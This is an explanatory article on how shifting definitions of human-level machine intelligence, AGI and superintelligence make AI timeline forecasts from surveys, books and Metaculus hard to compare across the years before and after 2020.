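# How changing definitions of human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence affect comparisons of AI timelines before and after 2020

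## What an AI timeline says, and why its definition matters

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give the years by which they think AI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of reaching that level. Such forecasts date back to at least 1972, when the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom, who ran a similar poll in 2012 and 2013, report Michie's survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

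People forecast several levels of AI. Human-level AI can do roughly what people can do, though each author has to decide which people and which tasks to count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has broad ability at about the human level or above, rather than skill at one thing such as chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

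Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a table of expert opinion, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, that gives 2040 as the median year for human-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It had 2,778 respondents, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probability forecasts and can revise them at any time, the community median for the "first general AI system" in late October 2026 was November 2030.

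These numbers would be odd if they all answered the same question. Researchers would have moved the date seven years later over a decade that ended with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and an online crowd would then have moved it seventeen years earlier. The three groups may instead have been predicting different events.

### An event, a probability and a year

Every forecast of this kind has three parts, and people tend to quote only the last. The first is the event being forecast. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus asks about a single system that meets a list of test conditions, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine, according to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's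 *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

The probability and the year only make sense together. A median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks there is also a 50% chance that it will happen later or never, so they are not predicting that it will happen in 2040.

In a survey, each respondent has their own median year. The 2040 in Bostrom's table is the median of these, so half of the respondents gave an earlier year for their 50% mark and half gave a later one. The mean of the same answers is 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers raise the mean a lot.

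The 10% and 90% years work the same way. The full row in Bostrom's table is 2022, 2040 and 2075. The typical respondent therefore gave roughly a 10% chance that the event would come by 2022, an 80% chance that it would come between 2022 and 2075, and a 10% chance that it would come after 2075. The fact that 2022 passed without such a machine is very weak evidence against the forecast, since respondents had considered that outcome 90% likely.

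Other publishers use different ranges. The dates in brackets beside Metaculus' median are the 25% and 75% points, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020). They enclose only the middle half of the probability, so a reader who mistakes them for a 10–90% range will think the crowd is much surer than it is. For the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) marks the 20% and 80% points on the published curve.

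| Forecast | When people answered | Even odds by | Time left at that point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 2040 | 27–28 years | 2022–2075 (10–90%) |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2031–2110 (20–80%) |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years | March 2028–October 2036 (25–75%) |

The fourth column makes the comparison less strange. Researchers in 2023 named a later year than those in 2012–2013, but they expected a slightly shorter wait.

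Many timelines also depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the number. Both surveys of researchers told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom also let respondents answer "never". For the 90% mark, 28 of their 170 respondents did so, and the averages exclude those answers.

Making a forecast conditional can considerably change its median year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts gave a median year of 2050 for a tightly defined AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's 50%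 year (2050) and its 75% year (2065), which puts the median without the assumption around 2057. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply, but the seven-year shift is as large as the difference between Bostrom's table and the 2023 survey.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) state all the parts of their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their event is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They think it will likely arrive during 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who expects governments to impose a slowdown could accept every technical judgement and still forecast a later year.

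### Who answered, and how the survey authors combined the answers

Differences in question format, rather than in definitions, could explain the seven-year gap between 2040 and 2047. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities and asked respondents for the years. Grace and colleagues did the same with half of their respondents, but gave the other half fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and asked for the probabilities. Answers in the first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. The published 2047 estimate combines the two with equal weight. In the format that Müller and Bostrom used, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2040, the same year as in Bostrom's table.

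The two teams also combined the answers differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski took medians of the raw 2023 answers from respondents who gave years. These put the 10%, 50% and 90% marks 5, 20 and 50 years away, in 2028, 2043 and 2073. Müller and Bostrom's medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075, so most of the apparent delay disappears when both surveys are summarized by medians.

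Researchers' beliefs about the speed of AI progress may have changed quite a lot in the decade to 2023, even if their forecast dates barely moved. The 2023 target, doing every task better and more cheaply than people, seems harder than the earlier one, matching a typical person in most professions. If the target became harder, a similar date suggests that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

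The respondents also differed. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from their list of the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended conferences devoted to AGI, a specialised part of the field. The conference group's median was 2040 and the most cited authors' was 2050. Measured from the cited authors' median, expert forecasts had moved three years earlier by 2023, rather than later. The Metaculus forecast comes from about 1,900 people of any profession who chose to take part.

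### How far wording alone can move a date

Grace and colleagues' survey came close to testing this experimentally. They asked some respondents, chosen at random, when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks and the two dates should be close.

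The answers came from the same population in the same month, so a change in beliefs over time does not explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what does. Only the tasks version told people to assume undisturbed science, and only the occupations version first had them think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, so the gap does not measure the effect of the definition alone. It does show that two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce dates decades apart, and that the year the public hears depends on which one is quoted. Adamczewski found that the tasks figure had spread much more widely than the occupations figure. Pooling both questions and taking medians moves the 50% year to 2073, but Adamczewski advises against reporting a single median year if it can be avoided.

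Smaller changes in wording also matter. Metaculus runs a second, less demanding question about a "weakly general" AI system. Its median in October 2026 was September 2027, three years earlier than the median for a "general" system. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the 2023 survey's term, high-level machine intelligence, and reports a median of 2030. But it defines the term as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, so physical tasks such as wiring houses and folding laundry no longer count.

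### Capability, deployment and social change

One explanation Grace and colleagues offer for their 69 years is that some people may have estimated when occupations would adopt AI, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of confusion as a major source of misunderstanding about AGI. They separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, even if only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use the capability in ordinary work and widely used products. The last stage begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states.

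A computer scientist and an economist can expect the same events and still give different AI timelines. Both might think that a laboratory will have a system able to do most economically valuable work by 2030, but that companies will then need years to reorganise around it, with no large effect on employment before 2045. Asked for a timeline, the computer scientist might say "AGI by 2030" and the economist "no major impact on labour until 2045". Sarma and colleagues use these two dates as an example, observing that computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the transformation. The dates differ because they refer to different events, so there is no disagreement for evidence to resolve.

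Real pairs are seldom so simple, because people also disagree about how long the gap is. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, however, had 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues allow that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. If one person expects a gap of two years and another expects thirty, their different dates for social change would reflect different beliefs about the world.

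There is some evidence that people disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the consequences of those capabilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar.

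That suggests a real difference of belief about the first stage, at least between these two groups. But part of the difference in their answers may come from the target. "My current work" means different tasks for a programmer at an AI company than for a nurse or a roofer, so people with identical views about AI would still give different answers. Sarma and colleagues hold that definitions explain part of the wider disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

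Even people writing about this problem can easily confuse the definitions. Sarma and colleagues at one point apply the older wording, about most professions and a typical human, to the 2023 survey, whose definition required AI to be able to do every task.

Targets can also change for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. Béchard describes a friend who believes that people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and that the standard has risen each time machines met it. A rising standard makes forecast dates later. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites narrow the target because they need conditions that someone can check, and that this probably makes their dates earlier.

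The forecast on the same Metaculus question was July 2032 in August 2025 and November 2030 in October 2026. The description of the event did not change between those dates, so the first explanations to consider are that forecasters changed their minds or that different people were forecasting. Bostrom's 2040 and Metaculus's 2030 differ in the event, the people, the method and the starting year. Nearly every comparison of timelines from before and after 2020 involves some differences of this kind, so it needs to establish whether an earlier date reflects a changed belief or a different event being forecast.

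## High-level machine intelligence: one term, several definitions

Most of the dates that people quote from surveys of AI researchers are forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. AI Impacts notes in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that at least three surveys use the acronym, that their definitions differ, and that the H can stand for "high-level" or "human-level". An HLMI date from 2013 and one from 2016 or 2025 are forecasts of different events.

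### Most professions, as well as a typical human

The idea of judging machines by the paid work they can do is older than the term "high-level machine intelligence". In 2005 the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Nilsson's test measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, and he later used about 80% of jobs as a threshold.

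Müller and Bostrom also based their definition on work. For their 2012–13 poll, they coined the term HLMI and defined it as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They based the definition on what a machine can do because it is unclear what counts as intelligence or whether it can be measured on a single scale. They avoided "human-level intelligence", which they considered elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They also avoided terms already in use, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which respondents would have associated with particular groups and opinions.

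The new term did not remove every difficulty. One expert said they could not tell what a "typical human" was, but eventually agreed to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. Three did, which is too few to show whether sceptics were staying away.

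They also had second thoughts about the word "most", which could refer to most of the professions on a list or to the professions that most working people have. A few occupations, such as driving and selling, employ very large numbers of people, so a machine might be able to do the work of most workers and still fail at most professions.

The combined median of 2040 matches that of the AGI conference participants, the largest of the four groups polled. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and for the most cited AI authors.

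Sources give different medians for the most cited authors. AI Impacts gives 2040 and credits the figure to Bostrom's 2014 book. But all three years it lists for this group (2022, 2040 and 2075) are identical to those for the whole sample, so someone probably copied the wrong line. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the group, and the group's means also differ from those of the whole sample. The paper's 2050 is the figure to use, especially in comparisons with later surveys, since those mostly sampled published researchers.

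### The same definition with other respondents

In early 2017 Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's definition in the survey behind *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The respondents were 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Walsh suspected that AGI specialists had made Müller and Bostrom's median too early. The results fit that suspicion, with medians of 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the roboticists. The readers' median was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's.

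Answers to the same wording, collected within about two weeks, therefore had medians 26 years apart. The AI authors' median was also 11 years later than that of Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors, although Walsh had thought that deep learning's several famous successes between the two surveys might bring the date forward.

The questionnaire's format may account for part of this. Walsh offered only six years, from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by interpolation. The HLMI question also came last, after respondents had judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, it instead followed a question about which research approaches respondents thought most likely to lead to HLMI.

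### Every task, better and more cheaply

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) kept the term but changed the definition, so that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In May and June 2016 they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to consider whether the machines were feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

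Definition A is stricter than definition B if anything that meets A must also meet B. Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Professions consist of tasks, so these machines can do every profession better than the people who work in it. They can therefore do most professions at least as well as a typical worker, which meets Müller and Bostrom's definition.

Machines that could do 60% of professions as well as an average practitioner, but at twice the cost, would meet the 2012–13 definition of HLMI but not the 2016 one. The 2016 definition requires machines to do a larger share of work to a higher standard, and it adds a condition about cost.

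One possible objection is that Müller and Bostrom describe a single machine, while Grace and colleagues refer to machines in the plural. A large collection of specialised programs might then meet the 2016 definition even if no single program met the earlier one. The objection does not apply if the collection counts as one system.

The 2016 definition also goes part of the way towards what Müller and Bostrom treated as a later stage, in which machine intelligence greatly surpasses every human in most professions. They asked how likely this was to happen once HLMI existed, and the median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Machines that narrowly beat human workers at every task would be well past HLMI in the 2012–13 sense but would not have reached this later stage.

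Grace and colleagues based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's but described it as more demanding. They wrote that surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. This explanation is in the supplement, and people who quote the results usually give only the acronym and the year.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) are inconsistent on this point even in the journal version of their paper, where they call Walsh's question "almost identical to ours". They compare Walsh's medians of 2061 and 2065 with their own respondents' median of 2057, and conclude that expert views on HLMI are similar outside machine learning. But Walsh used the older definition, which is easier to meet. If both groups read their definitions closely, similar dates would mean that Walsh's experts expected slower progress. The dates show agreement only if respondents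 paid little attention to the wording and answered a vaguer question about human-level AI.

### Putting a number on "most"

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people currently do for pay, at or above the level of a typical human. For 90% and 99%, they asked once about AI systems collectively and once about a single broadly capable system. The questions gave percentages rather than a vague quantity, and did not use HLMI, AGI or any similar term.

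The forecasts depended heavily on the share of tasks AI had to be able to do. The combined forecast gave AI systems collectively a 50% chance of being able to do half of tasks within about 12 years, 90% of tasks within 25 years, and 99% of tasks within 50 years. Raising the share from 90% to 99% therefore added 25 years. Requiring a single broad system added much less, about eight years at the 90% level and six at the 99% level.

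"Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and for these respondents that range covers dates from about 2030 to 2068. Müller and Bostrom therefore had good reason to wish they had been more specific.

The choice among these thresholds also affects how later readers see the survey. AI Impacts' list of surveys gives 2074 as the survey's 50% date for human-level AI, but that date is for a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the strictest of the five scenarios. The same respondents gave about 2043 for AI systems that could collectively do 90% of tasks.

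*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a similar threshold. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions asked 289 conference authors about "human-level machine intelligence", also shortened to HLMI. The questionnaire defines this as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The definition takes its tasks from O\*NET, a database of the tasks that current occupations require, and has no condition about cost. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

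Zhang and colleagues compare this with 2058, which they calculated from the 2016 data using their own method of combining answers, and describe expert forecasts as stable. However, the two dates are based on different definitions, and the 2019 definition is looser. Zhang and colleagues kept the 2016 wording for 49 people who had answered the earlier survey, and that group gives a cleaner comparison over time.

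The result from Zhang and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Both teams asked when machines could collectively do roughly 90% of paid tasks about as well as an ordinary worker, but the combined forecast was 25 years away in the 2018 survey and 41 in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The definitions are too similar to explain much of that difference. Part of it probably comes from the question format, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues only asked respondents to name years, while Zhang and colleagues also asked about fixed years, which again produced later dates. The 2018 sample also included attendees of a conference on human-level AI, who expected every scenario sooner than the other respondents did.

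A definition based on tasks can also be less demanding than it looks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. In the extreme case, machines could do 90% of all tasks but no complete profession, if the missing 10% included something essential to every job. Machines could therefore meet either the 2019 definition or Müller and Bostrom's without meeting the other, so neither definition is stricter.

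### Cognitive tasks only

The AI Futures Project's 2025 survey defined HLMI as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast for its arrival was 2030. Participants also predicted 2025 benchmark scores about right. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later.

This definition is looser than the 2016 one because it leaves out physical work and sets no cost condition. It can't be ranked as stricter or looser than Müller and Bostrom's. A machine that could do two-thirds of professions at an average standard would meet their definition but not this one. A system that excelled at all mental work but couldn't handle objects would meet this one, and might fail theirs if most professions involve handling objects.

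| Source and date of survey | Share of work | Human standard | Cost | Physical work | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | About 80% of jobs | Human performance in the job | No condition | Included | Not a survey |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No condition | Included | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues (2016) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included | 2061 |
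| Walsh (2017) | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No condition | Included | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics), 2039 (readers) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2018) | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | At or above a typical human | No condition | Included | 2030, 2043 or 2068 collectively; 2051 (90%) or 2074 (99%) for one system |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid worker | No condition | Included | 2060 |
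| AI Futures Project (2025) | Every cognitive task | Better than humans | No condition | Excluded | 2030 |

"Included" in the fifth column means only that nothing in the wording leaves physical work out. Respondents may not have thought about it.

Sarma and colleagues, who applied the older wording to the 2023 survey, define HLMI in both ways in the same RAND review. They define it in the summary as machines outperforming humans at every task, but in the chapter on definitions as systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, which they call the common definition in expert surveys. A reader could easily think the surveyed researchers gave 2047 as the date for typical human performance in most professions, when they gave it for a much harder target.

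### Why "all occupations" came so much later than "every task"

The 2016 survey also provides the best-known evidence that respondents' forecasts do not follow the logical relations between definitions. Grace and colleagues asked most participants about HLMI and a subset about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", as they did in 2023. In 2016, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years. For FAOL, the corresponding figures were 20 and 122 years.

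The two dates are far apart and in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The survey team saw the two questions as different ways of asking about the same thing, and the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) has a block of questions about occupations under the heading "HLMI via jobs".

Participants received randomized subsets of the questions (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016), so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the gap was also more than sixty years in 2022 and 2023, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

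The possible causes Grace and colleagues listed for the 2023 gap also apply to 2016, and the other surveys provide some evidence about each.

The FAOL question did not ask respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption, so they might have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. But Zhang and colleagues also left out this assumption when they surveyed new respondents in 2019, and the answer was still 2060. Their definition was easier to meet, which could mask some of the effect, but it would be surprising if it masked seven decades.

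Respondents' answers about particular jobs count against the possibility that they thought of "tasks" as mostly mental and "occupations" as including manual work. In the 2016 results, researchers who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away and the automation of AI research, which requires very little manual work, 124 years away. Those who had studied in Asia put them 30 and 109 years away. The occupations that 2023 respondents most often named as likely to be among the last automated were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

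The FAOL question explicitly excluded adoption, but its results are easy to mistake for an adoption forecast. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. It is harder to know how many survey respondents misread the question in the same way.

Before answering the FAOL question, people considered four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and in 2023 they also had to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Walsh's survey suggests that thinking about particular jobs does not always lead to very late dates, since the general readers had just considered 70 occupations and still gave 2039. But their question covered only "most" professions, so they didn't need to think about the hardest ones.

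The order of the questions seems the most promising explanation, perhaps together with different readings of "task". The date for *all* occupations depends entirely on the last one to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or their own job has a difficult case in mind, whereas "every task" may bring to mind ordinary tasks. The 2018 survey fits this explanation, because the forecast doubled when the question moved from 90% of tasks to 99%, which takes in more of the most difficult ones. The survey doesn't prove the explanation, since none of these surveys varied the order while keeping the definition fixed.

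### How literally respondents read a definition

Other answers also suggest loose reading. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Unless the others left that question blank, many of them gave a year for HLMI after saying that no method would contribute to it.

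In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of all occupations 104 years away, five years before the automation of AI researchers. In 2023, the combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, three years later than the forecast for every task. Different people answered many of these questions, and some may not have counted unsolved problems among the tasks of human workers. Even so, respondents do not appear to have derived the date for "every task" from the date for the hardest one.

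On the other hand, respondents in the 2018 survey clearly noticed the difference between 50%, 90% and 99%, which was obvious because they saw the questions in ascending order. People who see only one definition have nothing to compare it with, and may respond mainly to the general idea of machines as capable as humans.

These surveys don't show how much the stricter 2016 definition affected forecasts. A respondent who reads both definitions carefully should never give the 2016 version an earlier date than the 2012–13 one, but the size of the gap depends on how respondents read "every task". If they read it literally, the change could have added decades to their forecasts, as the last 9% of tasks did in 2018. If they read it as another phrase for human-level AI, it could have added almost nothing. Giving the two wordings to random halves of the same group would measure the effect, but none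 of these surveys did so.

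## Human-level AI and superintelligence in the books of 2014–2020

Three popular books brought the question of human-level AI to general readers: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and the writer Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Bostrom used the definition from his survey with Müller, and Tegmark used a more demanding one. Ford asked some of the best-known people in AI when human-level AI would arrive, without first agreeing with them on a definition.

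### Bostrom's two thresholds

The year 2040 in *Superintelligence* is the survey respondents' median estimate for HLMI, not Bostrom's own forecast. Readers could easily mistake it for a prediction of something more advanced. A Bloomberg article in the NZ Herald gave the survey's definition correctly but ended by saying that experts predicted "the end of human intellectual supremacy by midcentury". That goes beyond the definition, because a machine could be as good as a typical accountant without ending human intellectual supremacy.

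The book did estimate a date for one much narrower event. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Ford reminded Bostrom of his estimate that a computer would beat the world's best Go player in about a decade. A computer did so two years after the book came out. Bostrom replied that the estimate had assumed progress at the rate of the preceding years, and that DeepMind had then put good people and a lot of computing power into the problem. The error was easy to see because everyone agrees on what it means to win at Go.

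The stage beyond human level is superintelligence, which the book defines, as quoted by Müller and Bostrom, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program, however strong, and a machine that beats people by only a small margin, but "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. The definition doesn't list the domains, so two people could disagree about whether a particular system qualifies.

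The word "cognitive" leaves out physical work, as the AI Futures Project's definition of HLMI does. A system that could not handle objects might therefore count as superintelligent without counting as human-level in the survey's sense, though it might soon design robots that could.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, summarizes:

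- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organizing them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, and need not be faster than they are.

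How far superintelligence is from human-level AI depends on the form of superintelligence. If a program thinks as well as a person, its owners might get a speed superintelligence by running it on faster computers, or a collective superintelligence by making many copies, without any single copy becoming cleverer. A quality superintelligence would probably need new ideas.

Bostrom's wording also varies between the forms of superintelligence. He requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across "many very general domains", a looser condition than "virtually all domains". A very large team of AI programs could meet the first condition while remaining weak in areas where dividing up the work doesn't help.

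### The gap between human level and superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected a delay between HLMI and machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of reaching that second stage within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty.

The groups' median estimates differed much more for thirty years than for two. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a 90% chance that the gap would last at most thirty years, while the most cited authors gave 50%. For a gap of at most two years, the medians ranged only from 5% to 15%.

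Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents for a year when superintelligence would arrive, but the answers can be used to calculate a rough minimum probability by a given year. The whole sample gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. If the length of the gap does not depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. For the most cited authors, the same calculation gives at least 25% by 2080. The actual figures would be higher, because superintelligence could also arrive by these dates if HLMI came later and the gap was shorter.

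The survey's definition of superintelligence also differs from the one in Bostrom's book. The survey question is about machines that surpass every human in most professions, while the book's definition covers virtually all domains and requires machines to surpass "humans", which could mean typical people or the best ones. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so the 75% does not strictly apply to the book's definition.

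Some respondents disliked having to assume that HLMI would exist. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke complained that the question forced "non-believers" to accept a premise they rejected, which would make their answers hard to interpret. His remark appears in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, on the website of one of the conferences that Müller and Bostrom polled. The 10% and 75% in Bostrom's book are therefore conditional on HLMI existing, which a minority of respondents thought would never happen.

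### Tegmark's "any goal"

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* uses AGI for a machine that can achieve a broad range of goals and learn from experience. Its definition of human-level AGI, as quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, is more demanding: "the ability to accomplish any goal at least as well as humans".

Tegmark's definition is stricter than the one in Bostrom's book. A machine that matches people at every goal can do most professions, but a machine that can do most professions may still fail at many goals. Tegmark's definition can't be ranked against the one that Grace and colleagues used in their 2016 survey. It is looser in that it requires only equal performance and sets no limit on cost, but stricter in that "any goal" includes things nobody does for a living, such as bringing up one's own children.

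A machine meets Tegmark's definition only when its weakest ability reaches the human level. Computers already far outperformed people at arithmetic and chess in 2017, so a machine that just met the definition would already be well above human level in many respects. AI Impacts similarly notes that the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman in practice.

### Ford's poll of 23 researchers and entrepreneurs

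Ford interviewed 23 people between February and August 2018, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Ford asked each for the year in which human-level AI "might be achieved, with a 50 percent probability". Five declined to guess, and the other 18 gave years from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099.

Only the two people who gave the earliest and latest dates let Ford publish their names. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave 2200.

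Ford called the mean "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, most of which had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. Those surveys usually report medians, but this makes little difference, since the median of Ford's 18 guesses is 2093. Even if the five people who declined to guess had all given very early years, the median for the whole group would have been 2068, still later than most of the other surveys' dates. If all five had given very late years, it would have been 2118.

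The individual guesses were rough. Thirteen of the 18 were a whole number of decades after 2018, such as 50, 80 or 100 years. Four people expected human-level AI by 2040, but nobody chose a year between 2041 and 2067. The group's average therefore doesn't show that the guesses formed a small early cluster and a much larger late one.

Ford suggested that other surveys' dates differed from his partly because many had more respondents and some may have included people from outside AI research. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because Ford's published version, unlike Müller and Bostrom's, did not ask people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Hinton told Ford he saw "a big probability" of something other than AI wiping out humanity within the next hundred years. Anyone who allowed for such a catastrophe when choosing a year would have given a later one.

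Ford also asked about the obstacles to AGI in every interview, so the interviewees probably had the unsolved problems in mind. That may have made their dates later, as thinking about difficult occupations may have done in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

### What Ford's interviewees were forecasting

Ford used "human-level AI", "AGI" and "a true thinking machine" for the same thing, and the interviewees filled in the details differently.

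Kurzweil agreed that AGI and human-level AI are synonyms, and judged both by the Turing test. He had a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the test by 2029, under rules that allowed several hours of conversation. Kurzweil thought that a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to pass, because language draws on all of it. He also pointed out that failing the test does not show a lack of intelligence, since a whale is intelligent and would fail. On this reasoning, human-level intelligence would arrive by the date of the first pass, and possibly earlier.

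Brooks's standard for AGI required much more than conversation. When asked about the obstacles to AGI, he began with dexterity. Earlier in the interview, he had said that assembling IKEA furniture took about 200 different skilled movements, and estimated that months of work might get a robot to do a crude version of one of them. He also listed a memory of past experience, an understanding of living from day to day, and steady progress towards long-term goals. He said that an AGI equivalent to a human has "got to have that full awareness".

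A machine could pass Kurzweil's test in 2029 and still be unable to assemble a bookcase, which would prove Kurzweil right without proving Brooks wrong. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) nevertheless presented their dates as opposite answers to one question, with most of the field's estimates between 11 and 182 years away.

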